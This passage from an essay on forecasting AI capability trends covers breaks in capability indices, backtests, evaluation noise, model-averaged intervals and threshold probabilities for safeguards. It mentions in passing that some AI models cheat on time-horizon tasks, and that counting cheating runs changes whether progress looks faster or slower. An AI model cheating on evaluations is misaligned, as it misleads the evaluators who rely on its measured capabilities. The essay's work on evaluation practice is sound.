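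The same procedure gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up. Some of the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. GPT-4 Turbo set the record in April 2024 with 127.3. An error of a few points in GPT-4's score would change how slow progress looked just before the break.

Epoch notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the end of the interval. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises a similar problem for time horizons. A two-segment fit puts the break in February or March 2024, and several AI models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Epoch's fit to METR's horizons put the break in October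 2024, with a speed-up of only 40 percent.

Part of the mismatch may come from the formula, which doesn't allow sudden jumps. If reasoning models caused one in September, the fitted curve would have to start rising earlier to reach the new level in time. Epoch also didn't compare the break with smooth acceleration. Smooth acceleration could make two segments fit the data better than one line even without any particular turning point.

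### Whether the index could create the break

The index's scale comes from an assumed relation between capability and benchmark scores:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Suppose an older AI model scores 50 percent on a benchmark and a newer one scores 88 percent. These scores imply that the newer model is 2 units more capable if α is 1, but only 1 unit more capable if α is 2.

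The fitting procedure can estimate α from many overlapping results only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shape apart from its position and slope. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* questions that assumption. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the AI models of their time, so the benchmarks change along with the capability they measure. If benchmarks introduced around 2024 relate scores to capability differently, the index could bend without a matching change in capability. The essay suggests that a shared artefact of this kind might explain why METR's horizons also seemed to grow faster in 2024.

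This explanation is possible, but the essay doesn't show that it is correct. According to the essay, replacing the S-shape with another reasonable curve for all the benchmarks would leave the broad trend much the same. The bigger worry is that the shape may change from one benchmark to the next. Evaluators could test this by refitting the index with only benchmarks that existed before 2024, or by simulating steady progress with benchmarks whose shapes drift over time.

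A claim that progress is accelerating needs to name its scale, because the same accurate measurements can show acceleration on one scale and steady progress on another. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score, so steady progress in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) added more hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only slightly more than one doubling.

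### Forecasting releases that have already happened

Evaluators can compare trend shapes by backtesting, which means scoring each shape on releases later than those used to fit it. Ho and colleagues ran one backtest, in which a straight line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, which made the test especially hard for a straight line.

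Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the exercise with many cutoff dates. It used four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data, scored their predictions for later releases, then added one more observation and refitted them. Before running the analysis, it had chosen forecasts up to six months ahead as the main comparison.

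The candidates were:

- one straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning models and other AI models;
- a straight line with an optional break, chosen by BIC;
- five smooth curves that accelerate at different rates, the fastest of which becomes infinite on a fixed date.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting AI models, and another used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, either by holding each record's value until the next record or by drawing a line between consecutive records. Drawing the line prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

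Separate lines for reasoning and other AI models did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

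Epoch checked how robust the rankings were by dropping single observations or blocks of days and seeing whether a different curve ranked first. This is useful for a small data set, but Epoch describes the check as approximate, not as a formal test.

The separate lines succeeded partly because they were chosen in hindsight. Epoch's first forecasts for the Capabilities Index started from June 2024, when nobody could have listed "separate lines for reasoning models" as a candidate in a plan. Each fit in the backtest excludes later scores, but the candidate curves were still chosen with knowledge of what happened. For a fair test, evaluators would register the two lines now and score them on AI models that do not yet exist.

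The list also has no smooth curve that levels off. The result is good evidence against a single steady line on three of the measures, but it doesn't help much in choosing between acceleration and a coming plateau. The S-shaped pieces that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons would have been useful to add, though backtests on releases before mid-2026 would probably not have distinguished their curve from METR's exponential.

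### A stated trend meets new AI models

In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded both trends.

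Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the conditions for each figure. The February figure is for tasks that the AI models complete with 80 percent reliability under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The November figure applied at both 50 and 80 percent reliability. Without these details, readers might compare doubling times that describe different quantities.

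New AI models test a trend better than a backtest does, because AISI couldn't have fitted its earlier trends to their results. Both trends erred in the same direction. But AISI made the February estimate internally, and a public, dated forecast with a range would have let outsiders judge how surprising the new results were. Two AI models released close together may also share the same recent advances, so their results can't be counted as two independent failures of the trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the results mark a new, faster trend.

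Early signs of acceleration can also turn out to be right. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* recounts that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on six AI models, and that the January 2026 update also found faster growth. The update is only partly a fresh test because it re-estimated some of the same models. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of compute spending.

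### What a plan can fix

A plan for forecasting time horizons a year ahead might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The longest 50% horizon among eligible AI models released in the next 12 months, with cheating counted as failure |
| Eligible AI models | Every flagship release from five named developers, whether or not it sets a record |
| Tasks | One fixed version of the suite; if it changes, rerun at least six earlier AI models on the new version |
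| Window | Releases since January 2023, with results since 2019 and 2024 reported beside it |
| Shapes, in log₂ hours | A straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic, and a curve that levels off |
| Break rule | At least five AI models on each side; accept the break only if it passes the simulation test |
| Forecast date | Lock the forecast on 1 January and make no changes until the year ends |
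| Scoring rule | The logarithm of the probability given to the range that contains the result |

Fitting the trend to every flagship release avoids selecting lucky scores, but evaluators still need to forecast the longest horizon among next year's releases. They can do this by simulating those releases around the trend and taking the longest horizon from each simulation. They have to state how many releases they expect, because more releases give more chances of a high score.

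If a break fails the simulation test, evaluators can still register it as a candidate for the next forecast. If they have a reason to expect a break at a particular date, such as a new training method, they can also register that date in advance instead of searching for one. The evidence for the break then comes from AI models whose results were not used to choose it.

The scoring rule has to work even when AI models' abilities exceed what the tasks can measure. The forecasts from all three windows are above the 16 hours that METR's current suite can reliably measure, so a result of "at least 16 hours" would be consistent with all of them. Evaluators could divide the possible results into ranges, such as under 8 hours, 8 to 16 hours, and over 16 hours, and score the probability each curve assigned to the range that occurred. They would need longer tasks to distinguish a result near 43 hours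 from one near 209 hours.

How the quantity is defined can matter more than any of these choices. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times give a range of 18 to 31 hours four months later. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below that range if cheating runs count as failures and far above it otherwise. Evaluators who had not decided in advance how to count those runs could therefore have reported that progress was slowing down or speeding up.

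## Reporting uncertainty that includes the choice of curve

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide, even though METR calculated it by assuming that a single curve was correct. Evaluators who want their interval to include uncertainty about the curve first have to know which other kinds of uncertainty it already covers.

### Attempts, tasks and families

Suppose an AI model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. It has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 0.1 chance of solving each of the other 50, so its expected score is 50 percent. Its actual score could differ if it attempted the same tasks again or if it was given a new sample of tasks.

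*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of noise with the law of total variance. The variance of a single result equals the variance of the success probabilities across tasks plus the average variance of attempts at the same task. In the example, the first part is 0.4², or 0.16, because every probability is 0.4 away from the average. The second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. They sum to 0.25, so with 100 tasks the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points.

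Families of similar tasks increase the noise. If the 100 tasks came in 20 families of five, and the AI model had the same chance of success on every task in a family, the evaluators would have only 20 independent measurements of difficulty, so they would divide the 0.16 by 20 instead of 100.

| Noise included | Standard error, one attempt per task | Standard error, six attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
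| Attempts only | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Attempts and unrelated tasks | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Attempts and tasks in 20 families | 9.4 points | 9.0 points |

If the tasks came in families, evaluators who made six attempts per task and reported only the noise between attempts would understate the standard error by a factor of more than seven.

When Wang compared pairs of AI models, attempts usually contributed more noise than tasks did. Differences in task difficulty largely cancel in such comparisons, as they do when evaluators run the same tasks at every budget. If a second AI model's chance of success were 5 points higher on every task in the example, difficulty would add no noise to the gap between the two models' scores. The standard error of the gap would be 4.2 points with one attempt per task and 1.7 points with six.

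Wang found that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from variation between attempts was typically more than twice that from variation between problems. The ratio was about six in a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, comparing AI models problem by problem and averaging many attempts reduced the score gap needed for a significant result from about 12 points to between 2 and 4.

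These ratios don't apply to the score or time horizon of a single AI model, where differences between tasks don't cancel. In METR's data, for example, the choice of tasks matters far more than random variation between attempts.

### Carrying the noise into the curve

This noise makes the fitted curve's parameters uncertain. METR measures that uncertainty with a three-level hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, tasks and attempts before each refit.

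Redrawing at every level counts some of the noise twice, because the average result on each task already contains noise from its attempts. With six attempts at each of 100 unrelated tasks, the bootstrap would give a standard error of about 4.3 points instead of 4.2. On individual tasks, the bootstrap can instead understate the noise. If an AI model succeeded in all three of its attempts at a task, every redrawn attempt is also a success, so the bootstrap treats a fourth success as certain.

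Hierarchical Bayesian models handle such sparse results by borrowing information from related tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for this from the UK's AI Security Institute. The framework treats each attempt as a success or failure and relates the log-odds of success to whatever might affect it. For a time horizon, evaluators could write

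log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t) + family effect + task effect

The symbols β, h and t mean the same as in METR's curve. The family and task effects come from distributions whose spreads the software estimates along with the other parameters.

This is partial pooling, which pulls noisy results towards the average. Suppose the average success rate across families is 50 percent, and true rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 15 points. One family scores 90 percent from a few attempts, with a standard error of 20 points. Its pooled estimate moves 15² / (15² + 20²), or 36 percent, of the way from 50 to 90, which gives about 64 percent. (The software would do the equivalent calculation in log-odds.) The estimate for a family with many more attempts would stay closer to that family's own score.

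Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points, where conventional formulas are unreliable. But with so few results, the estimates can depend heavily on the priors, so the plan should specify them. Luettgau and colleagues also say that quality control is demanding, because analysts have to check that the software has converged.

Both methods leave out kinds of work that the task suite doesn't contain, and both assume a curve. HiBayES can compare several statistical models using WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC, but if evaluators report only the best-scoring model, its interval still leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model.

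### Adding the variance between curves

Evaluators can add the curve to the interval with the same law that Wang applied to attempts and tasks. Suppose curve m has weight w, estimate θₘ and standard error sₘ, and the weighted average of all the estimates is θ̄. If curve m is right, the distance from θ̄ to the true value has two parts, the error around θₘ and the gap between θₘ and θ̄. The error averages zero, so the square of the whole distance averages sₘ² + (θₘ − θ̄)². Averaging this over the curves gives

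total variance = Σ w × sₘ² + Σ w × (θₘ − θ̄)²

The first sum is the average variance within the curves and the second is the variance between them.

The table shows two invented cases. Each has three equally weighted curves, with a standard error of 0.5 doublings within each curve. The curves estimate an AI model's current time horizon in the first case and forecast its successor's in the second. The calculation uses base-2 logarithms of hours, so a difference of 1 is one doubling.

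| | Present horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 12, 9 and 8 hours | 24, 96 and 16 hours |
| In log₂ hours | 3.58, 3.17 and 3.00 | 4.58, 6.58 and 4.00 |
| Variance within curves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between curves | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| Centre | 9.5 hours | 33 hours |
| Approximate 95% interval | 4.5 to 20 hours | 6.4 to 173 hours |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the present horizon, where the interval would run from 4.8 to 19 hours without the variance between curves. Without that variance, the forecast interval would run from 17 to 66 hours and exclude two of the three curves' estimates, so it clearly needs to account for the choice of curve.

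Even an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind would reduce the forecast's standard deviation only from 1.21 to 1.11, assuming they removed all the variance within the curves and left the curves' estimates unchanged. Results closer to the forecast date would help more, because they could show which curve is wrong.

The total standard deviation of 1.22 depends on which curves the evaluators included. Without the one that predicts 96 hours, it would have been 0.58.

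### A dispute about coverage

Buckland, Burnham and Augustin proposed a closely related standard error in 1997. Kabaila, Welsh and Wijethunga (2019), in *Finite sample properties of the Buckland-Burnham-Augustin confidence interval*, write it out as

standard error = Σ w × √( sₘ² + (θₘ − θ̄)² )

The interval extends about two of these standard errors on each side of θ̄. Because the formula averages square roots, the standard error can't exceed the total standard deviation. It is 0.56 for the present horizon, which matches the total standard deviation to two decimals, and 1.15 for the forecast. Ecologists use the method widely.

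Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Frequentist model average estimators*, studied the large-sample behavior of averaged estimates and argued that this interval doesn't have its stated coverage, because the weights come from the same noisy data as the estimates. When two curves fit about equally well, a little noise can move a lot of weight from one to the other, and the averaged estimate is no longer normally distributed. Hjort later called it the "Smaller Scandal of Statistics" to choose weights cleverly and then treat them as if they had been fixed.

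In the earlier choice between a flat line and a sloping one, selecting by AIC gave about 31 percent coverage. Averaging the two lines with AIC weights and using Buckland's formula raises coverage to about 68 percent, still far below 95 percent.

Hjort and Claeskens reached their result by assuming that the true curve moves closer to the simpler one as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps the two hard to tell apart. Raftery and Zheng questioned whether that was realistic. In their *Rejoinder to the discussants* (2003), Hjort and Claeskens replied that they don't believe a parameter changes when a sample grows from 100 to 101 observations. They use the assumption because it gives good approximations for the sample an analyst has.

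In *On the asymptotic distribution of model averaging based on information criterion*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) defend Buckland's interval as valid when the true parameters stay fixed as the sample grows. They argue that it is, if anything, too wide, because its formula treats the curves' estimates as perfectly correlated.

Kabaila and colleagues calculated the coverage exactly for two nested linear regressions, rather than relying on a large-sample argument. With only one more observation than parameters, the interval's coverage was good. With ten more it was already poor, and in large samples the coverage of a nominal 95% interval could fall to 83%. Coverage was worst when the target quantity was strongly correlated with the term that the simpler regression leaves out, and it recovered when the data clearly separated the two regressions. Their large-sample results matched Hjort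 and Claeskens's curves, and they concluded that the interval "cannot be generally recommended".

This largely resolves the question for evaluators, who average mainly when the data don't show which curve is better. Wang and colleagues' result is more relevant to large evaluations in which one curve is clearly better, where averaging changes little.

### Other ways to build the interval

When one candidate curve contains all the others as special cases, evaluators can take the interval from that curve alone. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the corrected interval that Hjort and Claeskens proposed is equivalent to that interval in large samples, at least for linear combinations of regression coefficients. Averaging still gave more accurate point estimates in simulations. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) describes reporting the selected curve but computing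 the interval from the most general one.

For token budgets, none of the smooth candidate curves includes all the others as special cases. A model with a separate free value at each tested budget can match any of them at those budgets, but evaluators can't extrapolate from it. Forecasts therefore rarely have a usable curve that is general enough to include all the candidates.

Turek and Fletcher's tail-area interval, which *The Performance of the Turek-Fletcher Model Averaged Confidence Interval* (2015) examines, doesn't need one. For a 95% interval, its lower limit is the value L at which

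Σ w × (probability under curve m that the true value is below L) = 2.5 percent

The upper limit leaves 2.5 percent above it in the same way. In the forecast example, with a bell curve around each estimate, the interval runs from 9.6 to 158 hours. It is a little shorter than the one from the total variance, and it need not be symmetrical. Kabaila and colleagues report that intervals of this kind perform quite well unless the simpler curve gets too much weight, which tends to happen with BIC weights.

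Evaluators can also repeat the curve selection on each bootstrap resample, so that the choice of curve varies with the noise. This seems the better default when the target budget is within the tested range, while the tail-area interval seems better for a forecast with registered weights. Neither method guarantees that its intervals will have the stated coverage.

Another drawback of a longer candidate list is that it widens intervals that properly allow for selection, as *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (2026) notes.

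### One interval, a table or a plot

A single averaged interval is easy to use and hard to quote selectively, but it misleads when the curves form separate groups. Here the forecast's centre is 33 hours, while the combined distribution has one peak around 20 hours and another at 96. Values near 49 hours are less than a third as likely as values near 96.

A table by curve makes the disagreement visible:

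| Curve | Weight | Forecast | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend | 1/3 | 24 hours | 12 to 47 hours | 7% |
| Accelerating trend | 1/3 | 96 hours | 49 to 189 hours | 99% |
| Slowing trend | 1/3 | 16 hours | 8 to 32 hours | Under 1% |
| Combined (tail-area) | | 33 hours | 10 to 158 hours | 36% |

Readers can misuse this table by picking the row they like. Including the weights and the combined row makes this harder.

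Evaluators can also plot the result of every analysis they consider defensible, as Vaccaro did for her 2,430 specifications. Such a plot makes it easy to see which choices change the result. But it gives poor analyses as much space as good ones, and it can mix answers to different questions, such as horizons calculated with cheating counted as success and horizons calculated with it counted as failure.

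The share of analyses that exceed a threshold is not a probability, because it depends on which analyses were run. Suppose evaluators run each of the three forecasts in four versions. The first uses all tasks and measured task lengths. The second uses only private tasks, which lowers the forecast by 30 percent. The third corrects for noisy task lengths, which lowers it by 35 percent, and the fourth makes both changes. Six of the 12 results exceed 16 hours. If a colleague then adds two more accelerating curves that also predict about 96 hours, and runs them in the same four versions, 14 of 20 results exceed 16 hours. The share rises from 50 to 70 percent without any new data.

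Hjort's plot of 729 estimates for a single medical question avoids some of these problems. He estimated a 70-year-old patient's risk over one year from six characteristics. He could leave out each characteristic, give it a constant effect or let its effect change over time, which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. He plotted each estimate against a score for its expected error, so that readers could see whether the most accurate analyses agreed. Evaluators could make the same kind of plot, scoring each analysis by its error on left-out task families.

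The averaged interval works best as the headline result when the curves roughly agree. When they disagree, the table should come first. A plot of all analyses belongs in an appendix, with a separate panel for each target quantity.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Luettgau and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks tend to set thresholds as single values, such as 25 percent correct on a benchmark. Few people would consider an AI model harmless at 24.9 percent and dangerous at 25.1 percent, so Luettgau and colleagues argue for basing decisions on the probability that a model crosses the threshold. When curves disagree, evaluators have to calculate this probability under each curve and then combine the results.

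Suppose a developer has to add safeguards if the next AI model's horizon exceeds 40 hours. The combined chance of that in the table is 36 percent, the average of 7 percent, 99 percent and under 1 percent. Treating the forecast as one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.21 would give 41 percent, because a single bell curve puts too much probability between the forecast's two humps.

The 36 percent comes almost entirely from the weight on the accelerating trend. If that curve had 10 percent of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the chance would be 13 percent. If it had 60 percent, the chance would be 61 percent. Since no set of weights is clearly right, evaluators should report this range beside the main figure.

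The developer may still be able to make a decision when the range is wide. Suppose it considers missing a dangerous AI model nine times as bad as adding safeguards the model didn't need. If p is the chance of exceeding the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected loss when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10 percent. For p to fall below that level, the accelerating curve would need less than about 7 percent of the weight, so someone who thinks acceleration is unlikely but gives it more weight than that should still support the safeguards.

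The plan should fix the threshold, the action level and the range of weights. The report might then read: "The combined chance of exceeding 40 hours is 36 percent. It is 13 percent if the accelerating trend gets a tenth of the weight and 61 percent if it gets six-tenths. All three figures are above the registered action level of 10 percent."

### Simulating the plan before freezing it

Evaluators can find out how well a plan works before they have any real results. They invent a truth, simulate the evaluation many times, run the analysis code on each simulated data set and compare its answers with the truth they invented. For the token-budget evaluation, the steps might be:

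1. Write the complete analysis code, including the rules for failed fits, ties and targets that no curve reaches.
2. Choose the truths. One is a flat line, three are the candidate curves, and at least one is a shape outside the set, such as a late jump or a rise followed by a fall.
3. For each truth, simulate 1,000 evaluations with the planned numbers of families, tasks and attempts. Take the amount of noise at each level from earlier AI models.
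4. Run the same code on every data set, without adjusting anything by hand.
5. Record how often the test finds an effect when the line is flat, how far the estimated budget typically is from the true one, and how often the interval contains the true budget.
6. Revise the plan if the results are poor, and simulate again with new random numbers.
7. Register the plan, the final code and the simulation results before collecting the real data.

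Only the shape outside the set tests what happens when every candidate is wrong, though it is easy to skip. Suppose the best available curve misses the true value by one standard error. A 95% interval that assumes the curve is right then covers the true value only 83% of the time. If the evaluators quadruple the number of tasks, the standard error halves but the miss stays the same, and coverage falls to 48%. A simulation that used only the candidate shapes would not show this drop.

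With 1,000 simulated evaluations, an estimated coverage of 95 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 95 percent from 90 but not from 94. The simulations can take a lot of computing. For example, testing five assumed true curves with 1,000 evaluations each, 500 bootstrap samples per evaluation and four fitted curves per sample requires 10 million fits, or about 28 hours on one processor if each fit takes a hundredth of a second. A first round with 100 evaluations per true curve will catch most serious faults, including errors in the code.

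If coverage is too low, evaluators can add a curve, test more budgets or widen the interval. For example, if a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only 90% of the time because its standard error is too small, a nominal 98% interval would cover it about 95% of the time. Evaluators can revise the plan as often as they like, since no real result has influenced it. But the true curves they assume in these tests should be plausible, because almost any plan performs well if the assumed curve suits it.

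No analysis plan will perform well for every possible true curve. Evaluators could require at least 90 percent coverage for each candidate curve, accept less for the shape outside the candidate set, and publish both figures. Readers can then see how reliable the interval is if none of the candidates is correct.

### A checklist for the report

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard record to compare such a report with. The paper reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorts their recommendations into five categories: design, before execution, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication. Its online tool fills in many of the details from public sources.

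They applied it to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of AI model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt or sampling settings. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of AI model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold about half the time.

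The cards are a good place to record the basic facts about a run. Commitments made before the run go in linked preregistrations, and none of the framework's item groups is specifically about fitted curves. The checklist below adds items about the curve and shows the nearest card category beside each one.

| What to report | Nearest category in Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|
| The target quantity, including how cheating and blank answers count | Design |
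| A link to the dated plan, and every deviation from it | Design |
| False-alarm rate, typical error and coverage from the simulations | Before execution |
| AI model version, prompts, budgets and settings | Execution |
| Numbers of families, tasks and attempts, and which of them the interval resamples | Execution |
| Each curve's formula, weight, estimate and interval | Reporting and publication |
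| The combined interval, its method, and the variance within and between curves | Reporting and publication |
| The chance of crossing each threshold, by curve and across the registered range of weights | Reporting and publication |
| Doubts that the interval leaves out, such as kinds of work missing from the tasks | Reporting and publication |
| Analysis code and the result of every attempt | Lifecycle |

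Most of this reporting fits on two pages. If the evaluators have to keep the tasks private, they can still publish each task's length, an anonymous family label and the result of every attempt. Other analysts could then fit a curve that the evaluators did not consider.
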